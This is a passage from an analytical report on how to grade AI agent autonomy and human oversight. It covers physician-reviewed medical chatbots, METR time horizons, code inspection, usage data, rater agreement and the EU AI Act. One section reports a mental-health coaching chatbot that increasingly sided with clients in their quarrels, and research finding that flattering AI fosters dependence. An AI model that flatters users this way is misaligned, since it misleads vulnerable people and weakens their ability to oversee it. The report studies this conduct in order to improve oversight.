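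2. A second model checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times.
3. After the chat, the system writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
4. A physician reads and edits both, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The physician is in the loop for the advice, while nobody is in the loop for the questions that come before it.

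Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. The overseeing physicians accepted the message in 93% of cases, sometimes after editing it. They spent about 40% less time per case than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full consultation by text. Independent physicians judged that the edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93% of cases and made it worse in 22%. A physician's approval alone is therefore weak evidence that the advice got better. The check may still be useful, since its main purpose is to catch rare and serious mistakes, and 60 cases may contain very few.

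With this design, the patient can talk at once but has to wait for the diagnosis until a physician is free, which could be too long in an emergency. The physician also depends on what the chatbot asked, because a symptom that never came up won't be in the note. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case. Human clinicians working under the same rules covered even fewer, and Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good doctor wouldn't ask about everything on such a list.

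It is also sometimes unclear whether a chatbot is asking a question or giving advice. When three people labelled the turns of earlier AMIE conversations as medical advice or not, they agreed on only 80% of the turns. g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of her blood pressure would be helpful, which a strict reader could call a recommendation.

The phone agent's $50 limit follows the same principle but is much clearer, because software can compare two numbers. The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the point where talk starts to have lasting consequences the "commitment boundary". The agent can revise its idea of what the caller wants until that idea becomes a stored record, a plan or a request that other software may carry out. The survey also distinguishes between proposing an action, authorising it and carrying it out. The phone agent may propose a $200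 refund, but only staff may authorise it.

Callers hardly notice a check done by software. The freight agents had to submit every price to a tool that rejected offers above a fixed maximum, and tool calls added about a second to a reply. Approval by a person has to wait until someone is available, so the shop may have to call the customer back.

Speech makes it harder to tell when someone has agreed to something, because people also say "ok" just to show they are listening. Popoca Moran and colleagues played short sounds like this while the freight agents were talking. One system registered an agreement after an "ok" in 3 of 15 calls, another in 2 of 15, and the third in none. These numbers are small, but the phone agent could make the same mistake. If it offered store credit and took "mm-hm" for consent, the caller would give up her refund without deciding to. Two of the three systems also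 transcribed about 13% of spoken amounts incorrectly. An agent that reads the amount back and waits for a clear yes would avoid many of these mistakes.

Requiring staff to approve refunds does not stop the phone agent from promising them. If the agent assures a caller that she will get her $200 back, she may buy a replacement before the staff refuse the refund. A company could hold back almost nothing the companion chatbot does without also holding back its messages, since nearly all its effects come from the conversation itself.

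### Supervising replies that have already gone out

A person can still watch a conversation live if nobody reviews the replies beforehand. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the most intensive form of this. At a clinic in Boston, 100 patients described their complaint to AMIE by text before an urgent care appointment, and this version of AMIE did tell them about possible diagnoses. A physician followed each chat live on the patient's shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was in danger, if it seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it.

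The physicians stopped none of the chats. They made remarks to three patients, in one case because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. This kind of supervision doesn't delay the replies, but it occupies a physician for the whole conversation. The patient has usually read a sentence before the physician can object to it, so the physician can correct a wrong date afterwards but usually can't prevent a message from frightening the patient.

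The absence of stops is only partly reassuring. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, where problems are probably more common. Clinicians were meant to have the transcript when they later saw the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported not having had a chance to read it or its summary.

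Alan's chatbot, Mo, needs less of a doctor's time. It usually answers within seconds, and a doctor must then rate each message within 15 minutes. The doctor can hide a message or take over the conversation, and has to contact the patient at the end. Alan tells the public that every message is "verified by a doctor within 15 minutes", which readers could easily take to mean that a doctor checks each message before the patient sees it.

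During a three-week study, doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid three. Patients in these conversations typically replied after about a minute. A patient could therefore read a bad message, answer it and receive more advice based on it before a doctor stepped in, even if doctors often reviewed messages well before the deadline. Lizée and colleagues, most of whom work for Alan, report that the hidden messages did no harm. But false reassurance about chest pain could do harm in much less than 15 minutes. Mo avoids some of the risk by leaving conversations outside its scope to people. These made up 41% of conversations, and they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress.

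Therabot was built for the kind of distress that Mo avoids. According to Brodeur and colleagues, staff in its trial monitored every reply and contacted users when something went wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users did not have to wait for Therabot's answers, but a correction could reach them only after they had read the mistake. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the psychiatrist Michael Heinz says the team had to be ready to intervene "possibly right away". Thirteen corrections are very few for roughly 26,000 user messages, although the figure includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

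Reviewers are even further from the conversation in the largest of these arrangements. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a coaching chatbot that Grow Therapy's clients use between therapy sessions. It held about 350,000 conversations over ten months. While one model prepares a reply, a second checks the client's message for signs of danger. If it finds serious ones, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether the client may continue. Clinicians later read a random sample of conversations, along with others chosen mainly for safety alerts, low automatic scores or unusual length.

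The second model runs at the same time as the first, so it should add little delay. But it checks only what the client writes for danger, so a bad answer to a calm message can get through. Clinicians discovered one such fault only by reading conversations afterwards. The coach's answers tended to favor the client in quarrels with other people, and the more of the conversation it had in memory, the more its answers reflected the client's view. The company reduced the problem by shortening the coach's memory. Until then, clients had been getting one-sided advice that probably sounded kind and contained no single alarming sentence.

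Scult and colleagues, three of whom work for Grow Therapy, argue that clinicians could not review every conversation, partly because even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. That would also be a problem for the live supervision in Boston if it became routine. They also argue that there are too many conversations, which is less convincing for review after the fact. At five minutes per conversation, about 17 people working full time could have read all 350,000 in ten months, and Grow Therapy's network has more than 25,000 clinicians. Approving each reply before it goes out would be far harder, because somebody would have to be free whenever a client wrote.

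Selecting which conversations clinicians review makes better use of their time. They confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in the rest. That ratio doesn't measure how many serious problems are in the conversations nobody reads.

### The user as overseer

The user is the only person who sees every reply immediately and can always stop the conversation. Many users also say they check what they read. For *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots often. About 67% said they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 74% felt comfortable telling it when it was wrong.

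Pyae found no detectable link between how much users trusted a chatbot and how much they checked it (a correlation of 0.01). These users may check out of habit rather than distrust, in which case a more trustworthy chatbot wouldn't necessarily make them careless. The survey relied on their own reports, so it can't show how well they check. Nearly half of the users were in computing, and people who are comfortable correcting a chatbot may still miss its mistakes. Users rated their satisfaction higher (4.2 out of 5) than their sense of control (3.3).

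When Pyae asked respondents what they always checked, 68% named facts, 52% numbers and 48% output for work. A user can look up a fact or redo a sum, but someone who asks a companion chatbot whether her brother is avoiding her has nothing to look up. Even if she did, the answer could upset her before she checked it.

Users meet some of Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, since they have timely information and complete authority to stop. They may lack the ability to recognise a problem and the willingness to act on it, and a conversation can weaken both.

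A chatbot without any tools can have a large effect on how people feel and behave. Therabot could only write, yet users with depression reported an average 51% reduction in symptoms and improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. Because the people on the waiting list received no attention, the trial can't show how much of the improvement was due to what Therabot wrote.

Scult and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which flattering AI made people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI. This directly weakens the user's ability to check the chatbot. A user who has just quarrelled with a friend would have to notice that the chatbot is agreeing too readily just when she most wants it to agree. Reading more carefully wouldn't help much, because each reply may be reasonable given what she has told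 it.

Emotional reliance makes it harder to act on a doubt. Therabot's users often started conversations themselves, and they wrote more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior researcher, told Dartmouth that the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Unlike a programmer who refuses a bad command, a lonely person who closes a companion app may lose the only company available at night.

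The fourth premise is therefore true of only some users. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may be better able to judge the answer than any reviewer the company could hire. The users of a companion chatbot include people who are lonely or in distress, and the company doesn't know which ones. For that chatbot, the argument's conclusion is currently right: nobody who could reliably oversee a reply has to approve it. This is because of how the company runs the service, not the speed of conversation, since the company could hold the chatbot's text replies for review.

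### What a grading for dialogue would record

In a mixed-initiative dialogue, either side can take the lead. According to Pyae, Horvitz's principles for such systems gave an early account of the tension between automated action and user control. The scales in earlier sections barely cover who leads a conversation, although this affects how much control the user has. A scale for dialogue could begin with five questions.

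Levinson and Torreira explain that a speaker in a human conversation can choose who talks next, for example by asking someone a question. If the speaker chooses nobody, anyone may begin. A plain chatbot never speaks first, but Therabot prompted users every day for the first four weeks and then left it to them to write. Users had more control over contact in the second period, although the software was the same. Developers are now working on voice agents that speak unprompted, and *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) lists tests for this, including ProVoice-Bench.

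In a conversation, one side can ask the questions while the other sets the aim. AMIE led its patients through a fixed series of phases and brought them back when they strayed off topic, but the conversation was still about the complaint each patient had brought. A companion chatbot that keeps returning to the user's absent brother sets part of the aim itself, even if the user writes first every evening.

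An assessment should state whether anyone can hold a reply before it is sent and, if so, who can do this and for which replies. A physician held g-AMIE's diagnoses but not its questions. At Grow Therapy, software can pause a conversation before the next reply. Mo's messages go out without approval from Alan's doctors, but the doctors can stop Mo, even while it is composing a message.

*TASTE2* (2026) evaluates a speech model with a test that records whether the model stops and adapts when the user interrupts, and whether it wrongly starts talking when the user only pauses. But Xu and colleagues warn that stopping speech is separate from cancelling an action. For example, a phone agent could stop talking as soon as a caller says "no, wait" and still send the refund to the wrong card.

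**Which utterances commit someone?** For the freight agents, the answer determined whether an "ok" closed a deal. A shop would have to specify which of a caller's words count as acceptance and which of the agent's words count as a promise by the shop.

The four test systems would be recorded like this:

| | Companion chatbot | Phone agent | Coding agent | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start | User | Caller | Programmer | Agent, on its schedule |
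| Who sets the aim | User at first, but the chatbot can shift it | Caller, within the shop's policy | Programmer | Owner, in the instructions |
| Who can hold an output | The company could, but doesn't | Staff, for refunds above $50 | Programmer, for commands while approvals are on | The owner could, but hasn't arranged it |
| Who can break in | User | Caller | Programmer | Owner, if watching |
| What commits someone | Nothing formally, though the user may act on advice | Refund offers and the caller's acceptance | Commands more than words | Any reply that accepts or promises something |

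These answers describe separate features, and a company can change one without changing the others. If it let the companion chatbot send the first message every evening at ten, a conversation could begin without any input from the user. The chatbot's replies, and who reviews them, if anyone, would stay the same.

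## Ways to measure autonomy and what each one captures

An assessor could often find out who may start a conversation, or who can hold a reply, from a product's documentation. It is harder to establish how much a system does without people. An evaluator can look at which tasks an agent completes alone, how much help it needs, how its developers built it, or what happens when people use it. The same agent can score high by one method and low by another, because the methods measure different things:

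| What the evaluator observes | Method | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completes alone | Time horizon | Capability |
| Help it needs to reach a set success rate | Assisted evaluation | Capability, mixed with design |
| Its code and settings | Code inspection | Permitted autonomy |
| Records of its use | Usage study | Exercised autonomy |

### Skill: the length of task an agent can complete

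The best-known measure of what agents can do alone comes from the non-profit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses an agent's skill as a length of time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR calculates the horizon as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.
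2. The agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon and k the steepness of the curve. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The point with even odds is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at √(0.5 × 8) = 2 hours. In this example k is 1, so the odds halve each time the task doubles in length:

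| Human time | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore only 30 minutes. If the curve held at the extremes, its 99% horizon would be just over a minute. A shop that wants to leave refunds to an agent needs a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

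An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. The agent built on GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The newest horizons and their limits

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its older tasks, because the newest models could already do nearly all of them. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can complete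 doubles about every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon therefore applies best to tasks whose results software can check.

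Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon on software tasks might have a horizon of one to three minutes when clicking through a website.

Several analyses have tested how much the estimates depend on the method. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the estimate for the whole period since 2019 barely changed.

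*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the times humans took to complete tasks, which METR had treated as exact although some rest on very few attempts. The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

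The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't represent the same gain in skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

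### Why a horizon is not unattended running time

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person. METR explicitly says this does not mean the agent can work unattended for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so the same task might take an agent 20 minutes.

An agent can also run for a long time on very short tasks. The mail agent might confirm appointments for a year without its owner, but each reply would take a person two minutes. Similarly, METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The mail agent could therefore exercise a lot of autonomy with a horizon of only a few minutes.

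An agent can also have a long horizon but hardly any autonomy. This would be true of the coding agent if it had a week-long horizon and a programmer approved each of its commands. METR's test can't distinguish this agent from an unsupervised one with the same horizon, because nobody supervises either during the test.

### Need for help: the assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation in which a user gives an agent increasing help until it reaches a chosen success threshold, and records the kind of help given. An agent that reaches the threshold in the first round, without help, is at Level 5. If the agent falls short, the user adds the help typical of Level 4, such as approvals, then that of Level 3, such as advice, and so on. The evaluator then compares the record with the five user roles.

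Suppose an evaluator gives a coding agent 20 faults to repair, with T set at 90%. The developer later installs a better model, and the evaluator repeats the test:

| Round | Help available | Repairs with the old model | Repairs with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
| 2 | Approvals and passwords | 15 (75%) | Round not needed |
| 3 | Also advice and preferences | 18 (90%) | Round not needed |
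| Result | | Level 3 | Level 5 |

The result depends heavily on the threshold. With T at 75%, the old model would put the agent at Level 4, and with T at 60%, at Level 5. A single repair can also decide the result, since 17 successes in the third round would have sent the agent on to a fourth. An agent at Level 1 needs five rounds, or 100 runs here. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and adding or removing help from there.

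In the example, the agent rose two levels even though its developer had not changed how often it consults the programmer. So the test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to measure separately.

They could answer that design affects the result too. If the agent's software holds every command until somebody approves it, the agent can't run any commands in the first round, when nobody is there to approve them. Even an excellent model would fail that round and could reach Level 4 at most. This answer works if the evaluator leaves the approval prompts on, which the procedure doesn't specify.

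The answer doesn't help with agents that choose when to ask. Suppose the mail agent's owner has told it to ask whenever it is unsure. During the test nobody replies, so it guesses and still gets 19 of 20 messages right. It would be at Level 5, although in real use it would send its owner questions every day.

The problem arises because the test is described in two conflicting ways, as measuring how much involvement the agent requests and as measuring the minimum it needs to succeed. Evaluators could measure both by running the agent first with a user who answers every question, counting the questions, and then with nobody to answer, counting the successes. An agent that never asks and often fails would worry an overseer much more than one that asks often but succeeds without answers, which is merely cautious. Evaluators could identify the more worrying agent only by comparing the two counts.

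Neither version suits the companion chatbot, because a conversation has no pass mark. The test also works only if more help improves results. If the user makes mistakes, an agent could do worse with each round of help and never reach T.

### Design: inspecting the code

Evaluators can learn how much involvement an agent's design requires without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* tested this on AutoGen, an open-source framework that developers use to build agents. The researchers looked for settings in the orchestration code, the software that passes text between the models, the tools and the user. They rated five attributes, of which actions and environment concern the agent's impact and the rest concern oversight:

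| | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Sealed off from the machine it runs on | Open access to the internet and the machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of rounds | No limit |
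| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Displays or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Some ratings follow directly from one line of code. For example, developers can set AutoGen's human input setting to "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three ratings for the human in the loop.

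Three researchers rated ten applications and then agreed on a joint result. Eight of the ten could run any code, and seven never consulted the user after starting. All ten kept at least a log. Most developers had left AutoGen's default oversight settings in place, so the people who build a framework may influence the autonomy of many agents that others make with it. One application, Composio, departed from the defaults by consistently running code outside AutoGen's protected environment.

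Inspecting an agent's code is cheap and safe, and evaluators can do it before anybody uses the agent. But a setting can be misleading. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" asks the user for input after every step, but if its developer has also configured an automatic reply, it continues after a delay, so the user can veto a step but doesn't have to approve it. In applications with several agents, one may talk to the user while the others work without human input, so finding code that asks for human input doesn't show how much of the work that person controls.

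The ratings also count how often an agent consults someone, without regard to what about. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* asks whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. The answer may depend on what the clicks do. On the four test systems, two of the attributes give these results:

| | Actions | Human in the loop | What an inspector could miss |
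|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Lower | Lower, since it waits for the user after every reply | The user is not checking the replies before they take effect |
| Phone agent | Middle | Lower, since it waits for the caller | Nobody at the shop reviews small refunds |
| Coding agent, approvals on | Higher | Lower | The programmer may approve without reading |
| Coding agent, approvals off | Higher | Higher, or middle if the programmer decides when it stops | The programmer may be watching closely |
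| Mail agent | Middle | Higher | The owner's written instructions may tell it to ask |

The chatbot and the phone agent get the lowest rating for human involvement because the method treats any human input as oversight. An inspector could correct this by recording who supplies the input. The mail agent's rule about when to ask is in its owner's instructions, not in a software setting, so an inspector would have to read the instructions and guess how reliably the model follows them.

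### Use: what happens in practice

Usage records show how people and agents behave together, which neither a laboratory test nor an agent's code can establish. Anthropic's February 2026 study combined records of whole sessions from a single product, Claude Code, with traffic from companies that build on Anthropic's models, which covers thousands of products but only as separate tool calls.

In Claude Code, the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and almost all the growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, had climbed to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. New users could cause such a fall even if existing users gave the agent as much freedom as before. If newcomers double the number of turns and all of theirs are short, the share of turns above 45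 minutes drops from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

A faster model also changes the figure. Suppose the coding agent needs 60 tool calls for a repair, and its model takes 30 seconds to produce each one:

| | Tool calls | Seconds per call | Length of turn | Human inputs during the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 30 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| Model twice as fast | 60 | 15 | 15 minutes | 0 |

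If a model writes twice as fast, a 30-minute turn can shrink to 15 minutes, but the agent makes the same decisions and the programmer is no more involved. The effect is smaller if the tools take time. If 10 of the 30 minutes were spent running tests, the faster model would finish in 20. Anthropic already offers a mode that makes one of its models write 2.5 times as fast. Counting tool calls between human inputs would remove the effect of speed, although a more skilled model might need fewer calls.

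Turn length fits the other test systems poorly. The companion chatbot's turns each last a few seconds, however much the chatbot influences its user over a year. The mail agent's owner may give no input for months, so all the agent's work in that time would count as one turn, but someone who timed each run separately might record two minutes.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Anthropic's figures on experience come closer to showing how people supervise. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for less experienced users. Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

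Longer turns could produce much of the same increase, because they give users more time to interrupt. A user who interrupts 5% of turns of a given length would, if equally watchful from minute to minute, interrupt about 9.75% of turns twice as long (1 − 0.95²). Experienced users may well have longer turns, since they approve fewer actions by hand. Interruptions per hour of agent work would measure vigilance better.

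The reasons for stopping also matter. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, with these as the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply technical context | 32% |
| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
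| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

Three of the users' reasons for interrupting, covering 19% of interruptions, involve no mistake by the agent, so an interruption is not always an act of oversight. The agent asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. But the number of questions doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments, and some questions may have been unnecessary.

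Anthropic also found that its own staff intervened less between August and December 2025, falling from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the company's view that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them, though better models and better habits could both explain the drop.

To support the same view, Anthropic compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. This comparison is weak evidence because, as the company warns, the two figures are not directly comparable. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a human expert would need about 43 minutes for a task that takes the expert five hours, so both figures could describe the same task.

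### Scoring a million tool calls

The autonomy scores from 1 to 10 described earlier come from Anthropic's other source. Claude scored 998,481 tool calls for both autonomy and risk. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic can't tell whether the trades involved real money. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Few kinds of action scored high on both, and many of those that did were probably security tests.

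Claude also judged that a human was involved in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. When Anthropic checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for example when the text contained a message from a person who wasn't directing the agent. The true shares are therefore probably lower. But people may also have reviewed some of the work later, in ways that don't appear in the record.

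Sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If a coding agent makes 200 calls in one session and a refund agent makes two calls for each of 50 customers, the coding session accounts for two thirds of the calls but only one of the 51 jobs. The 73% is a share of calls, and the share of jobs with a person involved could be quite different.

All of these figures come from one company's models, and that company's model did the scoring. They also date from when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Now that auto mode is the default, a rise in automatic approval would no longer show that users had chosen it.

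### Later usage data

Other companies have since published their own data. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* sorts coding agents by turn length and human involvement, and focuses on the longest turns, as Anthropic did. It deliberately does not define autonomy, and its measure has the same problem with faster models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Turn length doesn't capture this parallel work. A researcher running five agents at once for 20 minutes delegates 100 minutes of work in 20 minutes, and can't watch all five closely. Dividing the agents' total working time by the time a person spends on them would account for the parallel sessions.

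OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) tracks agent usage, lines of code and numbers of experiments, all of which can rise without any change in supervision. The most relevant result is that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

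The 46% is surprisingly low for an agent with a horizon of a working week. On any curve like METR's, an agent succeeds more than half the time on tasks shorter than its horizon. If the curve is as steep as in the earlier example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 93% of three-hour tasks. But OpenAI's researchers set different tasks from METR's. Everyday work is also messier, and success in it is harder to define. METR had found that agents do worse on messy tasks.

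*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger gap. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam converted a general index of benchmark scores into METR's hours instead of using horizons that METR had measured. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, someone who wants to know how much work an agent can do unattended in a particular office should test it on that office's work.

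### Whether raters agree

An autonomy level is of little use to a regulator if two assessors assign different levels to the same system. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* checked how closely its three raters agreed by comparing their scores before they settled on a joint result. It used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

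The calculation needs only the share of matching ratings and how often the raters used each category. Suppose two people rate the autonomy of ten agents as lower, middle or higher. The table compares a varied group of agents with a group in which most are highly autonomous:

| | Varied group | Mostly autonomous group |
|---|---|---|
| Both say lower | 3 | 0 |
| Both say middle | 2 | 1 |
| Both say higher | 3 | 7 |
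| One says lower, the other middle | 1 | 0 |
| One says middle, the other higher | 1 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33.5% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.38 |

In the varied group, the 20 individual ratings consist of 7 lower, 6 middle and 7 higher. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the squared shares, 0.35² + 0.30² + 0.35² = 0.335. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, or (0.80 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335) = 0.70. In the other group, raters who guessed "higher" most of the time would often match by chance, so the same 80% agreement gives a lower kappa.

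The pilot's raters reached these values:

| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |
| All ratings together | 0.64 |

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* describes the overall figure as substantial agreement. It is higher than 0.54, the average of the values for the five attributes. This can happen because the raters used different categories for different attributes, so pooling the ratings lowers the agreement expected by chance. The values for individual attributes are more informative, and only those for orchestration and the human in the loop reached the threshold for "substantial".

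Agreement was lowest on actions, which sounds like the easiest attribute to judge. The paper attributes this to developers adding their own tools or using other frameworks, which may make the relevant code hard to find. The mix of applications probably contributed too, since eight of the ten were in the highest category, much like the second group in the example. A sample with more chatbots and limited agents would show how much each factor contributed.

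The test was small, with three raters and ten applications, and it covered only one framework. Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the categories, so confusing "lower" with "higher" counts the same as confusing "lower" with "middle". For scales with five or six levels, evaluators should use a weighted version that penalises larger disagreements more.

Feng and colleagues propose the user-role scale without checking whether raters agree on its levels. The AI Agent Index had a second researcher review each entry, but this is a weaker check than independent rating because a reviewer who has seen the first answer may accept it. To test the scale, two teams could separately rate the index's 30 agents from the same documents and compare the results. Agreement is also uncertain for Anthropic's scores, since a model may give a tool call the same score twice and still score it differently from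 a person who reads the whole record.

Even perfect agreement among inspectors wouldn't prove that their rating is correct. Three inspectors could all find "always" in an agent's code and rate it as closely supervised, even though an automatic reply lets the agent continue when the user is away.

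## What laws and safety rules need from a graded definition

Before deploying an AI agent, a company needs to know which legal duties apply. Laws that mention autonomy rarely make this clear. The EU's AI Act refers to levels of autonomy but doesn't define them, and several other laws use, instead of a scale, a yes-or-no test of whether a person is really involved.

### Autonomy in the EU's AI Act

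Under the EU AI Act, an AI system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, describe autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe a range from fully manual systems to systems that need no human involvement, and exclude only the fully manual ones. A system that responds only when someone types in a question still qualifies, provided nobody specifies its answer exactly.

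All four test systems qualify as AI systems, the companion chatbot as clearly as the mail agent. The definition depends more on inference than on working alone. A backup program that runs every night without anyone touching it isn't an AI system if it only follows rules that people wrote. The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

Autonomy also affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and policing. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, their oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". People assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state, which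 resembles the minimal risk condition for cars.

"Commensurate" doesn't specify what oversight a given level of autonomy requires. Suppose two employers use the same recruitment tool, which rejects weak applications by itself. One has a recruiter confirm each rejection, and the other has a recruiter read a sample every month. Both could argue that their oversight matches the tool's autonomy, and an inspector would have no defined level to hold them to. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough.

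The third mention of autonomy is in the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing a systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. The Commission's *Recital 111* page lists criteria including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability", the tools it can use, its training data and its number of users. Again, the rules don't define levels of autonomy. The criterion also applies to the model, so turning a coding agent's approvals on or off doesn't change the assessment.

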